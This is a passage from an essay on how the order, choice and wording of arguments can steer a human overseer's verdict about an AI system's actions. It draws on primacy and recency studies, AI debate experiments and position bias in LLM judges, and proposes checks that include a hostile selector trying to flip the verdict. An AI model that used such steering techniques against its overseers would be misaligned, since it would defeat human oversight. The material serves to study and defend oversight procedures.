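Part of this effect may have arisen because the strong model, when it spoke last, faced two copies of the same weak model that might already have agreed with each other. Instructing the strong model to be less agreeable increased its influence by about 10 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. Also telling the weak models to be more agreeable increased the strong model's influence further but made the group slightly less accurate, which suggests that the weak models' objections were sometimes useful.

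Xu and colleagues contrast their result with 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who rearranged opinions that AI agents had written independently and found that those placed later had more influence. Rearranging finished opinions changes only when the reader sees each one, whereas in a live discussion early speakers also influence what later speakers say. If Hugh consults a panel of advisers, he could reduce that influence by collecting their written opinions before any of them speaks.

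The first speaker's influence may fade as a discussion continues. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI agents playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American debate political questions for ten rounds. They tried all six speaking orders. Early on, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

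The later arguments may not have corrected the effect of the opening, because a strong bias in the underlying models would also lead to the same outcome whatever the order. Bandaru and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards the Democrats, and Republican agents generally drifted towards the other two agents during debates. For their main experiments, the researchers let the neutral agent speak first so that neither partisan could set the tone.

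### The time between speeches and the verdict

In 1959 the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that the same two speeches can lead people to favour either side, depending on when they hear each speech and when they decide. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, the experiment used an edited transcript of a lawsuit over a faulty vaporiser, with the plaintiff's case in one block and the defendant's in another. Miller and Campbell varied the time between the blocks and the time before people gave their opinions.

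They explained this by proposing that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, and that the first speech leaves a slightly more lasting impression. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work. Both speeches start with a strength of 10. After a week the first has fallen to 5 and the second to 4, and after two weeks the first has fallen to 4.

| Timing | Strength of first speech | Strength of second speech | Which speech had the advantage |
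|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, immediate verdict | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| No gap, verdict a week later | 5 | 4 | First |
| A week's gap, immediate verdict | 5 | 10 | Second |
| A week's gap, verdict a week later | 4 | 4 | Neither |

The last column shows the pattern Miller and Campbell found. If Hugh reads the case for the dam in March and the case against it in April, then gives his rating the same afternoon he reads the second case, the opponents have an advantage because he remembers their case better. He could reduce that advantage by rereading both cases in one sitting before he decides.

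Forgetting can't explain everything. The judges of the detective stories read both sides within minutes and decided straight away, so according to the table, neither side should have had an advantage. In another experiment, 160 students read excerpts from a jury trial and favoured whichever side came last. Adding material from a different trial, either between the two sides or before the verdict, made no difference, possibly because the added material was too short for the students to forget much.

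Research on trials is similarly divided. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that recency effects are pervasive in criminal trials. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that the earlier experiments had not followed courtroom procedure closely enough. He kept the structure of a criminal trial, changed the order of witnesses and testimony, and found a primacy effect instead. *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports mixed results in the persuasion research that Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale began after the Second World War. In some experiments the first speaker had the advantage, in some the last, and in some neither.

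A designer can't correct for order by subtracting a standard amount from the first or last speaker's score. Asking for a rating after every item tends to favour later items, as the belief-adjustment model predicts, but a strong opening account, a long delay or a discussion among the judges can favour earlier ones. The designer has to measure the effect in the procedure being used, or arrange the procedure so that order favours neither side on average.

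### Sharing out the first and last word

One way to treat the sides equally is to have them speak at the same time. In each round, each side writes a statement without seeing the other's and can reply only in the next round. This removes the second speaker's extra chance to attack, but it slows the exchange and leaves both closing statements unanswered.

Hugh still has to read one statement before the other, even if they appear side by side. Carro and colleagues therefore swapped the two sides' statements within each round in their 2026 experiments, so that each side appeared first equally often. This doesn't work for speeches given in turn, because a reply makes no sense before the statement it answers. Testing the opposite order then requires a new debate, in which the AIs may also say different things.

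Simultaneous turns may not always be worth the trouble. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports no significant difference in AI judges' accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates. A designer would have to check whether the same holds for Hugh.

Tossing a coin to decide who goes first takes less work. If the designer tosses it publicly, a selector can't choose the order to suit a favoured side. Over 1,000 decisions, the number of times each side goes first would rarely differ from 500 by more than about 30. But Hugh may decide about the dam only once, and a fair coin doesn't make that verdict depend any less on who goes first.

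Counterbalancing uses each order equally often instead of leaving the order to chance. With two sides, one copy of Hugh hears the supporters first and another hears the opponents first. This takes twice as much work, but comparing the two copies shows how much the order matters, which we can't learn from one copy given a random order.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives a reason to want that information. It analyses a simple model in which debaters take turns revealing facts to a judge. Suppose that, with perfect play, the judge's final rating of the dam would be 0.7 if the supporter spoke last and 0.5 if the opponent did. The debaters could then successfully defend any rating between those two, with the advantage going to whoever spoke last. Even if the true rating were exactly in the middle, at 0.6, the debate could end with an answer that was wrong by 0.1. A large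 difference between the two orders is therefore a sign that the debate isn't reliably leading to accurate answers.

The designer could also let the first speaker reply at the end to correct a misleading rebuttal. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, this reply helped an AI judge whose reasoning the researchers had weakened, but not a normal one. It also lets one side speak both first and last, and a debater who knows that nobody can answer can make bolder claims. The rules should at least ban new evidence from the final speech, as they did in the detective debates.

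Courts differ on who speaks last. In American federal criminal trials, the prosecution gives the first closing argument, the defence answers, and the prosecution may then reply. This is usually justified on the grounds that the prosecution has to prove its case. In the Crown Court in England and Wales, the defence speaks last. If Hugh's procedure required the dam's supporters to prove their case, a designer could give them the last word because of that burden, or give it to the opponents for fear of building a bad dam. Either choice might change the verdict, so the designer should make it before knowing which side needs the help.

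### Too many orders to try

Counterbalancing is easy with two speeches because they have only two orders. Three have six, and ten have 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800. If each argument took ten minutes, hearing all ten in every order would take about 690 years. A computer that needed one second to predict Hugh's verdict for each order would finish in 42 days. With the 24 arguments that fit into four hours, even a computer that made a billion predictions a second would need about 20 million years.

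Some of those orders make no sense. If the ten items are five arguments and a reply to each, only 113,400 orders put every reply after its argument, and only 120 put every reply immediately after its argument. Limiting the orders in these ways helps Hugh understand the material, but it also means that every reply comes later than the argument it answers.

The easiest way to balance a long list is to use one order and its reverse. Every argument then comes before each of the others half of the time. But the arguments in the middle stay near the middle, which can skew the verdicts. Suppose Hugh considers three claims, about the drowning child, the suit and the difference between the cases, and still rejects whichever comes last. If the order is drowning, shopping, parity, he rejects the parity claim, and in reverse he rejects the drowning claim. The shopping claim never comes last, so he concludes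 both times that he may buy the suit, and the two verdicts seem to agree on that point.

A Latin square avoids this problem. It is a set of orders in which every item appears exactly once in each position. Here is one for four arguments, A to D, where each row is the order for one copy of Hugh.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Copy 2 | B | C | A | D |
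| Copy 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Copy 4 | D | A | C | B |

In this square, each argument also comes immediately after each of the others once, so B directly follows A in only one of the four orders. A Latin square made by starting with ABCD and moving the first letter to the end each time would lack this balance. B would directly follow A in three of the four orders, and any influence of A on how Hugh heard B would count too heavily.

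Ten arguments need only ten orders for the same kind of balance, which would take about 17 hours of listening in total. (An odd number of arguments generally needs twice as many orders as arguments.) But a small set of orders can't balance every longer sequence. For instance, C might seem convincing only to someone who has already heard both A and B, and C comes after both in just one of the four rows above, compared with a third of all possible orders. The designer should also assign the arguments to the letters at random, since a selector who could choose the assignment might look for one that favoured a particular verdict.

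### What an average leaves unsettled

Once several copies of Hugh have heard the arguments in different orders, the designer has to combine their verdicts. In the earlier example with two equally strong arguments about a dam, Hugh ended at 0.375 if the case against it came last and at 0.625 if the case for it did. The average is 0.5, which favours neither side.

But neither copy of Hugh gave a rating of 0.5. If leaving the valley alone is rated 0.49, Arthur would build the dam if it went by the average or by one copy's rating, but not if it went by the other's. Another overseer might give ratings of 0.49 and 0.51 in the two orders, which have the same average even though the order hardly matters to this overseer. Averaging removes the advantage that order gives one side, but it doesn't make either copy's judgement stable, so the procedure should report the spread of the ratings along with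 the average.

AI judges show the same limitation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, models judged debates in both orders. This made the results less variable, but it didn't change the judges' average preference for a position in the order or significantly improve their accuracy. The paper suggests that random order is enough when the aim is to measure accuracy across many questions, whereas the earlier *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* recommended judging each question in both orders.

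Removing a bias also doesn't make judges better at picking the right answer. If the order caused the gap in the detective debates, using each order in half the debates would have given an accuracy of about 52 per cent, halfway between 63 and 41. Neither side would have had an unfair advantage, but the judges would have done barely better than guessing.

Averaging can discard something Hugh has learned. In the 1948 survey about foreign reporters, averaging the two orders would mix answers from people who had just thought about reciprocity with answers from people who hadn't. The designer should therefore vary only the items whose order doesn't help Hugh understand the material.

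### Equal length

If one side may write more than the other, it can make more points and take up more of Hugh's attention. In early experiments for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the researchers struggled to tell whether a change had improved the debates or whether AI judges preferred longer arguments. A word limit is the obvious remedy. It also keeps people reading, which is partly why Carro and colleagues chose 100 words per turn for debates with human judges.

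The longer speeches in the detective debates also contained an additional reason and more facts, so the judges may have responded to those rather than to length. The estimated effect of 11.1 points was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 22.

Equal length isn't always fair either, because it often takes longer to answer a claim than to make one. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 150 words. Alice makes five claims about the dam in 30 words each, and Bob needs 60 words to answer each one properly. He has room to answer only two, and Hugh may assume that he had no answer to the rest.

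The designer could limit the number of claims as well as the number of words, but this would hurt a side whose case depends on many small points, and debaters would try to squeeze several claims into one sentence. The designer could instead let Bob choose one claim for a longer exchange. That would leave less time for other arguments, and Bob would choose the claim that made Alice look worst, which might not be the one that mattered most to the decision. Hugh could choose the claim himself if he had a list of the ones Bob had not answered.

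### Plain restatement

Warning Hugh about rhetoric is unlikely to be enough. The judges of the detective stories reported a biased argument in 55 per cent of the debates where a side used a rhetorical device, but also in 49 per cent of those where neither did. When a side had used a device, only 30 per cent of judges could identify that side, and 11 per cent could name the device. People familiar with the device sided with the speaker who used it as often as people who weren't.

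Judges who correctly identified the side using a rhetorical device chose that side less often than the other judges did (48 per cent against 63). However, they were no more accurate overall. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but they answered the question about bias after giving their verdicts, so those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

A designer could instead have a third party restate both cases before Hugh reads them. This person would replace jargon with ordinary words, cut repetition and make vague numbers exact. If two accurate descriptions might lead to different choices, such as the number of people saved and the number who die, the restatement could give both. The same person could introduce the question before either side speaks, so that Hugh's first account of the dam doesn't come from someone who wants to build it.

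Having the arguments restated gives the restater much of the power the designer was trying to take from the debaters. Someone who shortens "the families would lose the homes their grandparents built" to "the project requires relocation" removes a reason to object along with the emotive language. An AI restater might make such changes in thousands of cases without anyone noticing a pattern. Each side should therefore be able to reject a restatement of its own case, and Hugh should be able to see the original. A side could abuse this veto by rejecting every version that sounded less impressive than its own.

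Plain wording doesn't fix bad reasoning. "Either we build the dam or the town has no electricity" is plain, but it is a false choice if the town could build a wind farm. The restater could add the missing option, but that would be arguing against one side. It seems better for the restater only to make explicit the assumption that the dam is the town's only possible source of electricity, and to leave the opponent to raise the wind farm.

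Liu and colleagues suggest a different kind of help, based on proposals for courtroom judges. Before deciding, Hugh would use a checklist to assess whether the evidence supported each claim, whether the reasoning was valid and whether each side had answered the other's objections. They have not tested this, and the items would need to be chosen carefully. Telling Hugh to look for physical evidence, for example, might help only in some cases. Judges who mainly relied on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others, but most of the benefit came from the story about the necklace, where the thief's heels had marked the carpet. In the story about the quarterback, these judges did slightly worse than the rest.

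### Letting the overseer choose what comes next

After each argument, Hugh could choose what to read next from a menu instead of following a fixed sequence. He would get a definition when he needed it and a reply while the argument was fresh in his mind. Nobody else could steer him just by setting the reading order, although whoever designed the menu would still influence him through its titles and the order in which it listed them.

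In debate experiments, giving judges more control has not clearly helped. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* left out debates in which the judge asks questions, because *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had found no improvement from them with either human or AI judges. But those debates were short, and asking a debater a question differs from choosing arguments from a large pool.

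The greater difficulty is that Hugh's choices depend on what he has already read, so two copies who start with different pages may then choose different arguments. The designer can't counterbalance the rest of the sequence without taking the choice away from him. This also makes Arthur's task harder, because it has to predict each of Hugh's choices as well as his verdict, and an early mistake could lead it to imagine him reading arguments he would never have chosen.

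One compromise is to give every copy of Hugh the same core list, let each copy read it in any order, and provide extra items on request. Each copy would finish the list before giving a rating. He could then reread a one-page summary from each side in a single sitting. Half of the copies would start with the supporters' page and half with the opponents'.

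## Checking whether the selection steered the verdict

Suppose Hugh has finished the core list, reread both summaries and approved the dam. To find out whether the selector's choices decided this, the designer can rerun the reflection with a different order, then a different selector, then different wording, then an added argument that the selector left out, and finally a hostile selector asked to obtain the opposite verdict.

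Hugh can't take part in most of these reruns because he has already heard the arguments. The designer needs either simulated copies of him that each start afresh or other people. To have a good chance of detecting that order moves approval from 50 to 60 per cent, an experimenter needs almost 400 people for each order, and the result describes the group, not Hugh. Simulated copies can show that Hugh himself would have answered differently, but only if the simulation is accurate. The designer could sensibly run most checks on copies and use people to test whether the copies' order effects resemble real ones.

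### Repeating the reflection unchanged

A simulated overseer may answer the same question differently on different runs, so the designer should first repeat the reflection unchanged. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) did this in *Will the Judge Flip?* with four small open models that judged which of two responses was better. Repeating the judgments with the responses in the same order changed none of the 100 verdicts checked for each model. Swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47 of them, so random variation between runs can't explain those changes.

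Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 AI judges 15 legal appeals that had divided real judges. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the judge. To estimate how often verdicts would change by chance, they counted how often each judge gave its most common answer when it saw no arguments. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 97 per cent of the time, so two runs in the same order should disagree at most about 6 per cent of the time. Reversal changed 18 per cent of its verdicts, which looks like a real effect of order. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92 per cent of the time, so two runs in the same order could disagree up to 15 per cent of the time. Reversal changed only 11 per cent of its verdicts, which chance alone could explain.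 The baseline is rough, because a judge's verdicts may vary more or less when it is given arguments.

### Changing the order

Suppose Hugh starts at 0.5 and approves the dam if he finishes above 0.5. He follows the simple belief-adjustment model, in which each supporting argument removes a fixed share of his doubt and each objection removes a fixed share of his belief. He hears four arguments, which can be arranged in 24 orders. Electricity (strength 0.6) and jobs (0.3) favour the dam, while flooded homes (0.5) and harm to fish (0.2) count against it.

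| Argument Hugh hears last | Orders that give "yes" | Orders that give "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 6 | 0 |
| Jobs | 6 | 0 |
| Fish | 3 | 3 |
| Homes | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

When Hugh hears the argument about the fish last, he says yes only if he heard about the homes before the electricity. A random order would produce a yes 62.5 per cent of the time, but someone who picks the order can get either answer. Hugh finishes at 0.78 if he hears both objections first and at 0.34 if he hears both supporting arguments first.

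The designer can run all 24 orders of four arguments, but has to sample when the list is longer. If 5 per cent of orders flip the verdict, 59 random reruns have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, because 0.95^59 is slightly less than 0.05. If only one order in a million flips it, 59 reruns have about a 0.006 per cent chance of finding one, and the designer would need three million reruns to reach 95 per cent. A selector who can predict Hugh is more likely to find such an order. Ten arguments have about 3.6 million orders, so three or four would flip the verdict at that rate, and the selector could search all the orders for them.

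How much this matters depends on when the designer runs the check. If a selector has already used a one-in-a-million order, random reruns will expose it at once, since practically all of them will reach a different verdict from the official one. But sampling is inadequate for deciding beforehand whether it is safe to let someone else choose the order. Drawing the order at random in public is safer.

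The designer should look at individual verdicts as well as averages, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. One of Suttle and Lillis's judges, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, chose the party it saw first in 51 per cent of trials, so on average it had no noticeable preference for either position. Reversing the order still changed 58 per cent of its verdicts, more than the 40 per cent or so that its general inconsistency could explain.

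A verdict that flips when the responses are swapped is also less likely to be correct. In Shaik and colleagues' tests, the models' original verdicts matched the benchmark's answers 47 to 51 per cent of the time when the swap reversed them, and 60 to 69 per cent of the time when it made no difference. But at least three in ten of the verdicts that the swap didn't change were still wrong.

A designer can check moral verdicts for contradictions even though nobody has a benchmark answer. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) compare a model whose moral verdict depends on order to one that outputs 4 for 3 + 1 but 5 for 1 + 3. Either inconsistency shows that something has gone wrong, even to someone who doesn't know how the model reasoned. The comparison holds only where the order gives the model no information. They simulated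 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four of the leading models of early 2026, giving each model one consideration for an action and one against. Changing the order altered the verdict in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, though chance may explain some of this because they ran each conversation only once.

On average, the later consideration had a significant advantage when the two arrived in separate messages, but order had no significant effect when they arrived together. Splitting them across messages instead of presenting them together changed 10 to 24 per cent of verdicts, so the designer should vary the timing as well as the order.

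Reruns take time, so to predict which verdicts need one, Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity just before it gave its first verdict. Given one verdict that would flip and one that wouldn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to flip 62 to 85 per cent of the time. This might help a designer decide which of Arthur's millions of predictions to check, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, and nobody has measured how many reruns it would save.

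Reordering can't reveal an omitted objection, a slanted phrase or an idea that captures every copy of Hugh.

### Changing the selector

Having a second selector choose from the same pool, with the same time limit and without seeing the first one's list, can reveal some of what reordering misses. In the example of ten evenly matched arguments, the first selector showed Hugh four in favour and one against, which left him 89 per cent confident in the dam. A second selector who picked two in favour and three against would leave him 33 per cent confident.

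Suttle and Lillis's experiment gives an idea of how much this can matter. Four AI advocates of differing ability wrote the arguments, and each appeared at random on either side of the cases. If only the cases had mattered, each advocate should have won about half the time. The stronger advocate in a pair won 58 to 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won from 63 to more than 90 per cent of the time.

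Some of those wins may have been deserved, because a better advocate may find a better argument. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates each argue against itself, and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but the differences were small. So content seems to have mattered somewhat, though it may not explain most of the gap between advocates. For Hugh, the designer could separate the influence of content from that of writing by having one writer draft both selectors' choices.

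Two selectors may agree because they share a blind spot, especially if they are copies of one model. Their agreement can also reflect a problem with the judge. In the main experiment, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the judges least affected by who wrote the arguments, seemingly because it couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. It wasn't resistant to argument, since it switched in about four trials out of five when it was given only an argument against its own initial answer.

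### Changing the wording

Next, someone other than the selector rewrites the material and a fresh copy of Hugh reads it. Asking Hugh to imagine other wordings isn't enough, since that instruction did not reduce framing effects among the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied.

The designer can also ask the opposite question. If Hugh says yes to "Should we build the dam?", he should say no to "Should we leave the valley as it is?" *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which language models face the same moral dilemma in two opposite wordings. A model that answers no both times has favoured inaction both times. Asking models to state the relevant moral principle in one sentence before applying it made their answers more consistent, but two other prompts that involved reasoning increased the bias towards "no". Some of the improvements came with more yes answers to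 both questions, so a designer who counted only the double noes could mistake a new bias towards "yes" for a reduction in bias.

Hugh can answer no to both questions without making a mistake. He may want a smaller dam, which neither question offered. The check also misses any slant that the two versions share. If both call the valley "undeveloped", changing the other words won't show how that one affects his answer.

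### Adding what the selector left out

The real Hugh can take part in this check, because the designer only has to give him one more argument. But he would hear it last and after committing to a verdict, and either of these could change its effect. Fresh copies of Hugh can hear the new argument at different points in the sequence.

If the verdict changes, the designer still needs to check whether the argument deserved to change it. It helps to compare the argument's effect with that of an irrelevant remark. Tennant and colleagues added either a relevant new fact or a remark about the weather to conversations with models. For example, if a model had advised someone to expose a resort's unethical practices, the relevant fact might be that the person had no internet connection and was leaving in two hours. Relevant facts moved the models' average recommendations by as much as 0.66 on a scale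 from −1 to 1, while remarks about the weather had no effect. If such remarks moved Hugh as much as a missing objection did, the designer would learn little from the objection's effect.

A verdict that doesn't move can also be misleading. On dilemmas that an AI might face, Claude Opus 4.6 shifted by only 0.15 on average when given a new reason for acting, but it shifted more when given a new reason against. An overseer with the same tendency could pass the test just because the omitted argument favoured action. The designer should therefore add the strongest omitted argument from each side, one at a time.

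Even that may not be enough if the selector left out several arguments. In the earlier example, Hugh heard four of the five arguments in favour and one of the five against. Adding one omitted objection lowers his confidence from 89 to 80 per cent, and he still approves. Adding all four lowers it to 33 per cent, and then adding the remaining argument in favour raises it to 50. Some omitted arguments may also matter only in combination, and there can be many combinations to test. If Hugh heard 24 arguments from a pool of 100, the other 76 form 2,850 pairs. Reruns also cannot reveal an argument that was never in the pool.

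### Asking for the opposite verdict

A hostile selector looks for these combinations. The designer gives it the same pool of arguments and the same time limit, forbids false statements, and asks it to get Hugh to give the other verdict. Ideally, a rival selector tries to get the original verdict under the same rules. If both succeed, the procedure lets the selector determine the verdict, even if the original selector never used that power.

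The designer can learn which freedoms make the attack possible by granting them to the hostile selector in stages. The selector might at first control only the order of the arguments, then also the choice of arguments, and then also the wording. In the example with 24 orders, controlling the order is enough for the attack to succeed. If the attack succeeds only once the selector can reword the arguments, the designer knows to take wording out of the selector's control.

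How the attack succeeds also matters. If the hostile selector changes Hugh's mind by showing him two sound objections that the original selector left out, the first verdict was probably the steered one, and those objections belong on Hugh's list. An attack that works only by hiding the case for the dam shows that Hugh can be steered, but it gives no reason to doubt his original answer.

Searching a simulation of Hugh also finds the simulation's mistakes, along with Hugh's weaknesses. Suppose the simulation wrongly predicts that one order in 10,000 would flip Hugh's verdict. Among the 3.6 million orders of ten arguments, it would produce about 360 false flips, compared with three or four real ones. The designer should test any successful order on a separately built simulation, or on people, before concluding that it would flip Hugh's verdict.

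If the attack fails, the designer learns only that this attacker couldn't steer Hugh with the time and computing power available, and a more capable selector might still succeed. The records of successful attacks show how to steer Hugh, so the designer should keep them away from anyone with a stake in his verdicts and out of Arthur's training data.

### Why approval afterwards proves little

It would be much easier to show Hugh how the selector chose the arguments and ask whether he is satisfied, but his answer would be weak evidence of whether the selection steered him. Carlsmith points out that new values tend to make the process that produced them look good, as with the person brainwashed to care only about paperclips. If a slanted selection made Hugh love dams, he would have good reason, by his new standards, to be glad he read it.

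Suppose Hugh would approve of 95 per cent of fair reflections and 90 per cent of steered ones. His approval would then multiply the odds that the reflection was fair by only about 1.06, while his disapproval would halve them. The designer should therefore ask Hugh whether he approves, and take a complaint seriously, but shouldn't treat his approval as enough to show that the reflection was fair.

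People will even defend verdicts they never gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. The experimenters then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements without changing the ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

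These participants had opinions on the questions. The reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on a nine-point scale, and they missed almost a third of reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme rating. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals. Still, participants caught nearly half of the reversals, and Hugh would have spent much longer on his verdict than they spent on the questionnaire.

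The arguments Hugh uses to defend his verdict may come from the same source as the verdict. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), philosophers read pairs of moral stories and were then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which would justify judging the boxcar stories differently. When two pairs both came in orders that encouraged philosophers to judge the stories in each pair differently, 70 per cent endorsed the doctrine. When both pairs came in the opposite orders, 28 per cent did. Among those with doctorates who specialised or were competent in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. Many philosophers in both groups could have said that their ratings fitted their principles, because the order had apparently influenced both the ratings and the principles. The follow-up experiment did not reproduce the smaller effect of a single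 pair, and it did not test two pairs together.

### Warning the overseer

The designer might warn Hugh about order effects before he starts. A reader of Schwitzgebel's article suggested doing this with philosophers and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel replied that this could plausibly shrink the effect but might also enlarge it. He and Cushman suspect that order influences people partly through their wish to be consistent, so a warning could make Hugh even more eager to make his later answers match his first. Schwitzgebel added that if a warning made answers stable, those answers might still be wrong.

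A warning doesn't tell Hugh how much to correct. If he knows that people often give too much weight to whatever they hear last, he may discount a final argument that deserves its influence. A selector who expected this could put the strongest objection last so that Hugh would discount it.

The designer can test a warning on four groups of copies of Hugh, with one warned and one unwarned group for each of two argument orders. A useful warning would bring the verdicts from the two orders closer together. The designer should also check that warned copies still respond to relevant new arguments, because a Hugh too suspicious to change his mind would show no order effect either. Instructions may help more if they give him something to do, such as rereading both sides before giving his rating, but this also needs testing.

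### When the orders disagree

After these checks, the designer may still have 15 orders that give "yes" and 9 that give "no". Arthur needs a rule for what to do next.

The strictest rule would let Arthur act only on conclusions that hold in every order of the arguments. This would prevent anyone from getting the dam built by finding a favourable order, but an opponent could block it by finding a single unfavourable one among the 3.6 million possible orders of ten arguments. The rule can also leave Arthur with no conclusions to act on. None of the three claims about the drowning child and the suit would hold in all six orders, even if Hugh is far surer of the drowning claim than of the other two. The designer could soften the rule by requiring agreement only in 59 randomly drawn orders, which would stop opponents from blocking a decision with one rare order.

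Carlsmith gives some reason to expect that part of a verdict will survive. People who disagree about the best voting procedure may still all reject one that makes everyone lose horribly. Similarly, copies of Hugh who disagree about the dam may all refuse to flood the homes without warning, and Arthur can rule that out straight away. Carlsmith also suggests that some indeterminacy in the rest of the verdict may be tolerable, just as there are bald people even though nobody can specify exactly how little hair makes a person bald. If several reflective verdicts would each be better than acting on Hugh's present opinion, waiting for a single correct one may achieve nothing.

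This is persuasive when the remaining options are all acceptable, for example if the copies disagree only about which of two similar sites to use, but less so when the choice is between building the dam and leaving 400 families in their homes. Whoever picks among the tolerated verdicts would also have power over those families. Carlsmith is tentative about tolerance, and also argues that a person's hypothetical selves are only advisers and that the actual person has to decide how far to trust them. For an important decision, that would mean asking the real Hugh, although Arthur couldn't ask him about billions of small ones.

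Taking the majority would always produce an answer unless the orders split evenly, and no single odd sequence could decide it. But the majority depends on which arguments are in the pool. If someone replaces the point about fish with a second version of the point about flooded homes, and Hugh doesn't notice the repetition, 10 of the 24 orders lead to yes and 14 to no, so the majority changes even though no one has chosen the order. A count also ignores how firmly each copy holds its view. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky rejected simple majorities among people for a similar reason, suggesting that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

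Showing Hugh the disagreement between his copies seems the best first response, because he may be able to resolve it himself. He may realise that he had forgotten the flooded homes by the time he heard about the jobs, or that he cares about one claim much more than another. But the order and wording used to describe the disagreement could also sway him. For example, "Most versions of you approved" and "more than a third of you refused" both describe the 15–9 split. The designer can present the disagreement to fresh copies in several ways and see whether their answers are closer together than before.

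If they aren't, the designer could show those copies their own disagreement, and so on. Carlsmith notes that if ten copies of a person check each step for a thousand years, one can always ask why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of copies to check the first. Some people also have no further preference to find, and their reflection might never settle on one view, as Marcello's objection anticipated. The designer can reasonably fix the number of rounds in advance and stop if the gap has not narrowed.

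The remaining possibility is to treat the question as open and fall back on a cautious default. The 15–9 split is what Yudkowsky called *spread*. He used *muddle* for wishes that contradict themselves, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Hugh would be muddled if he would regret the dam once it was built but resent its absence if it wasn't. The designer can measure spread by using more copies and more orders, but a muddled Hugh would be dissatisfied with either answer, so the designer would do better to look for the conflict behind his dissatisfaction.

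Yudkowsky wanted an AI to leave options open where people's future decisions are unpredictable, and to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, humanity's very distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but it would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now. A valley is easier to flood later than to restore, so on this view nine noes out of 24 should be enough to delay the dam.

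But caution favours whoever benefits from delay. An opponent of the dam could delay it by making Hugh's verdict unstable, without having to persuade him, and the town would meanwhile go without the electricity. Yudkowsky came to share part of this worry. In the same essay, he reconsidered his rules about how much agreement an AI should need, because they might create too much inertia and make early design choices hard to change.

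A designer can limit the damage by matching the rule to the stakes. For low-stakes, reversible actions, a majority of random orders may be good enough. An irreversible action should go ahead only if the verdict for it holds under every sampled order and against a serious hostile attempt to overturn it. Where delay would itself do lasting harm, as when a patient needs treatment within the hour, the default should be whatever leaves the most options open rather than inaction. The designer has to write down these rules before seeing how the orders divide, since someone who already knows the split can get the verdict they want by choosing the rule.
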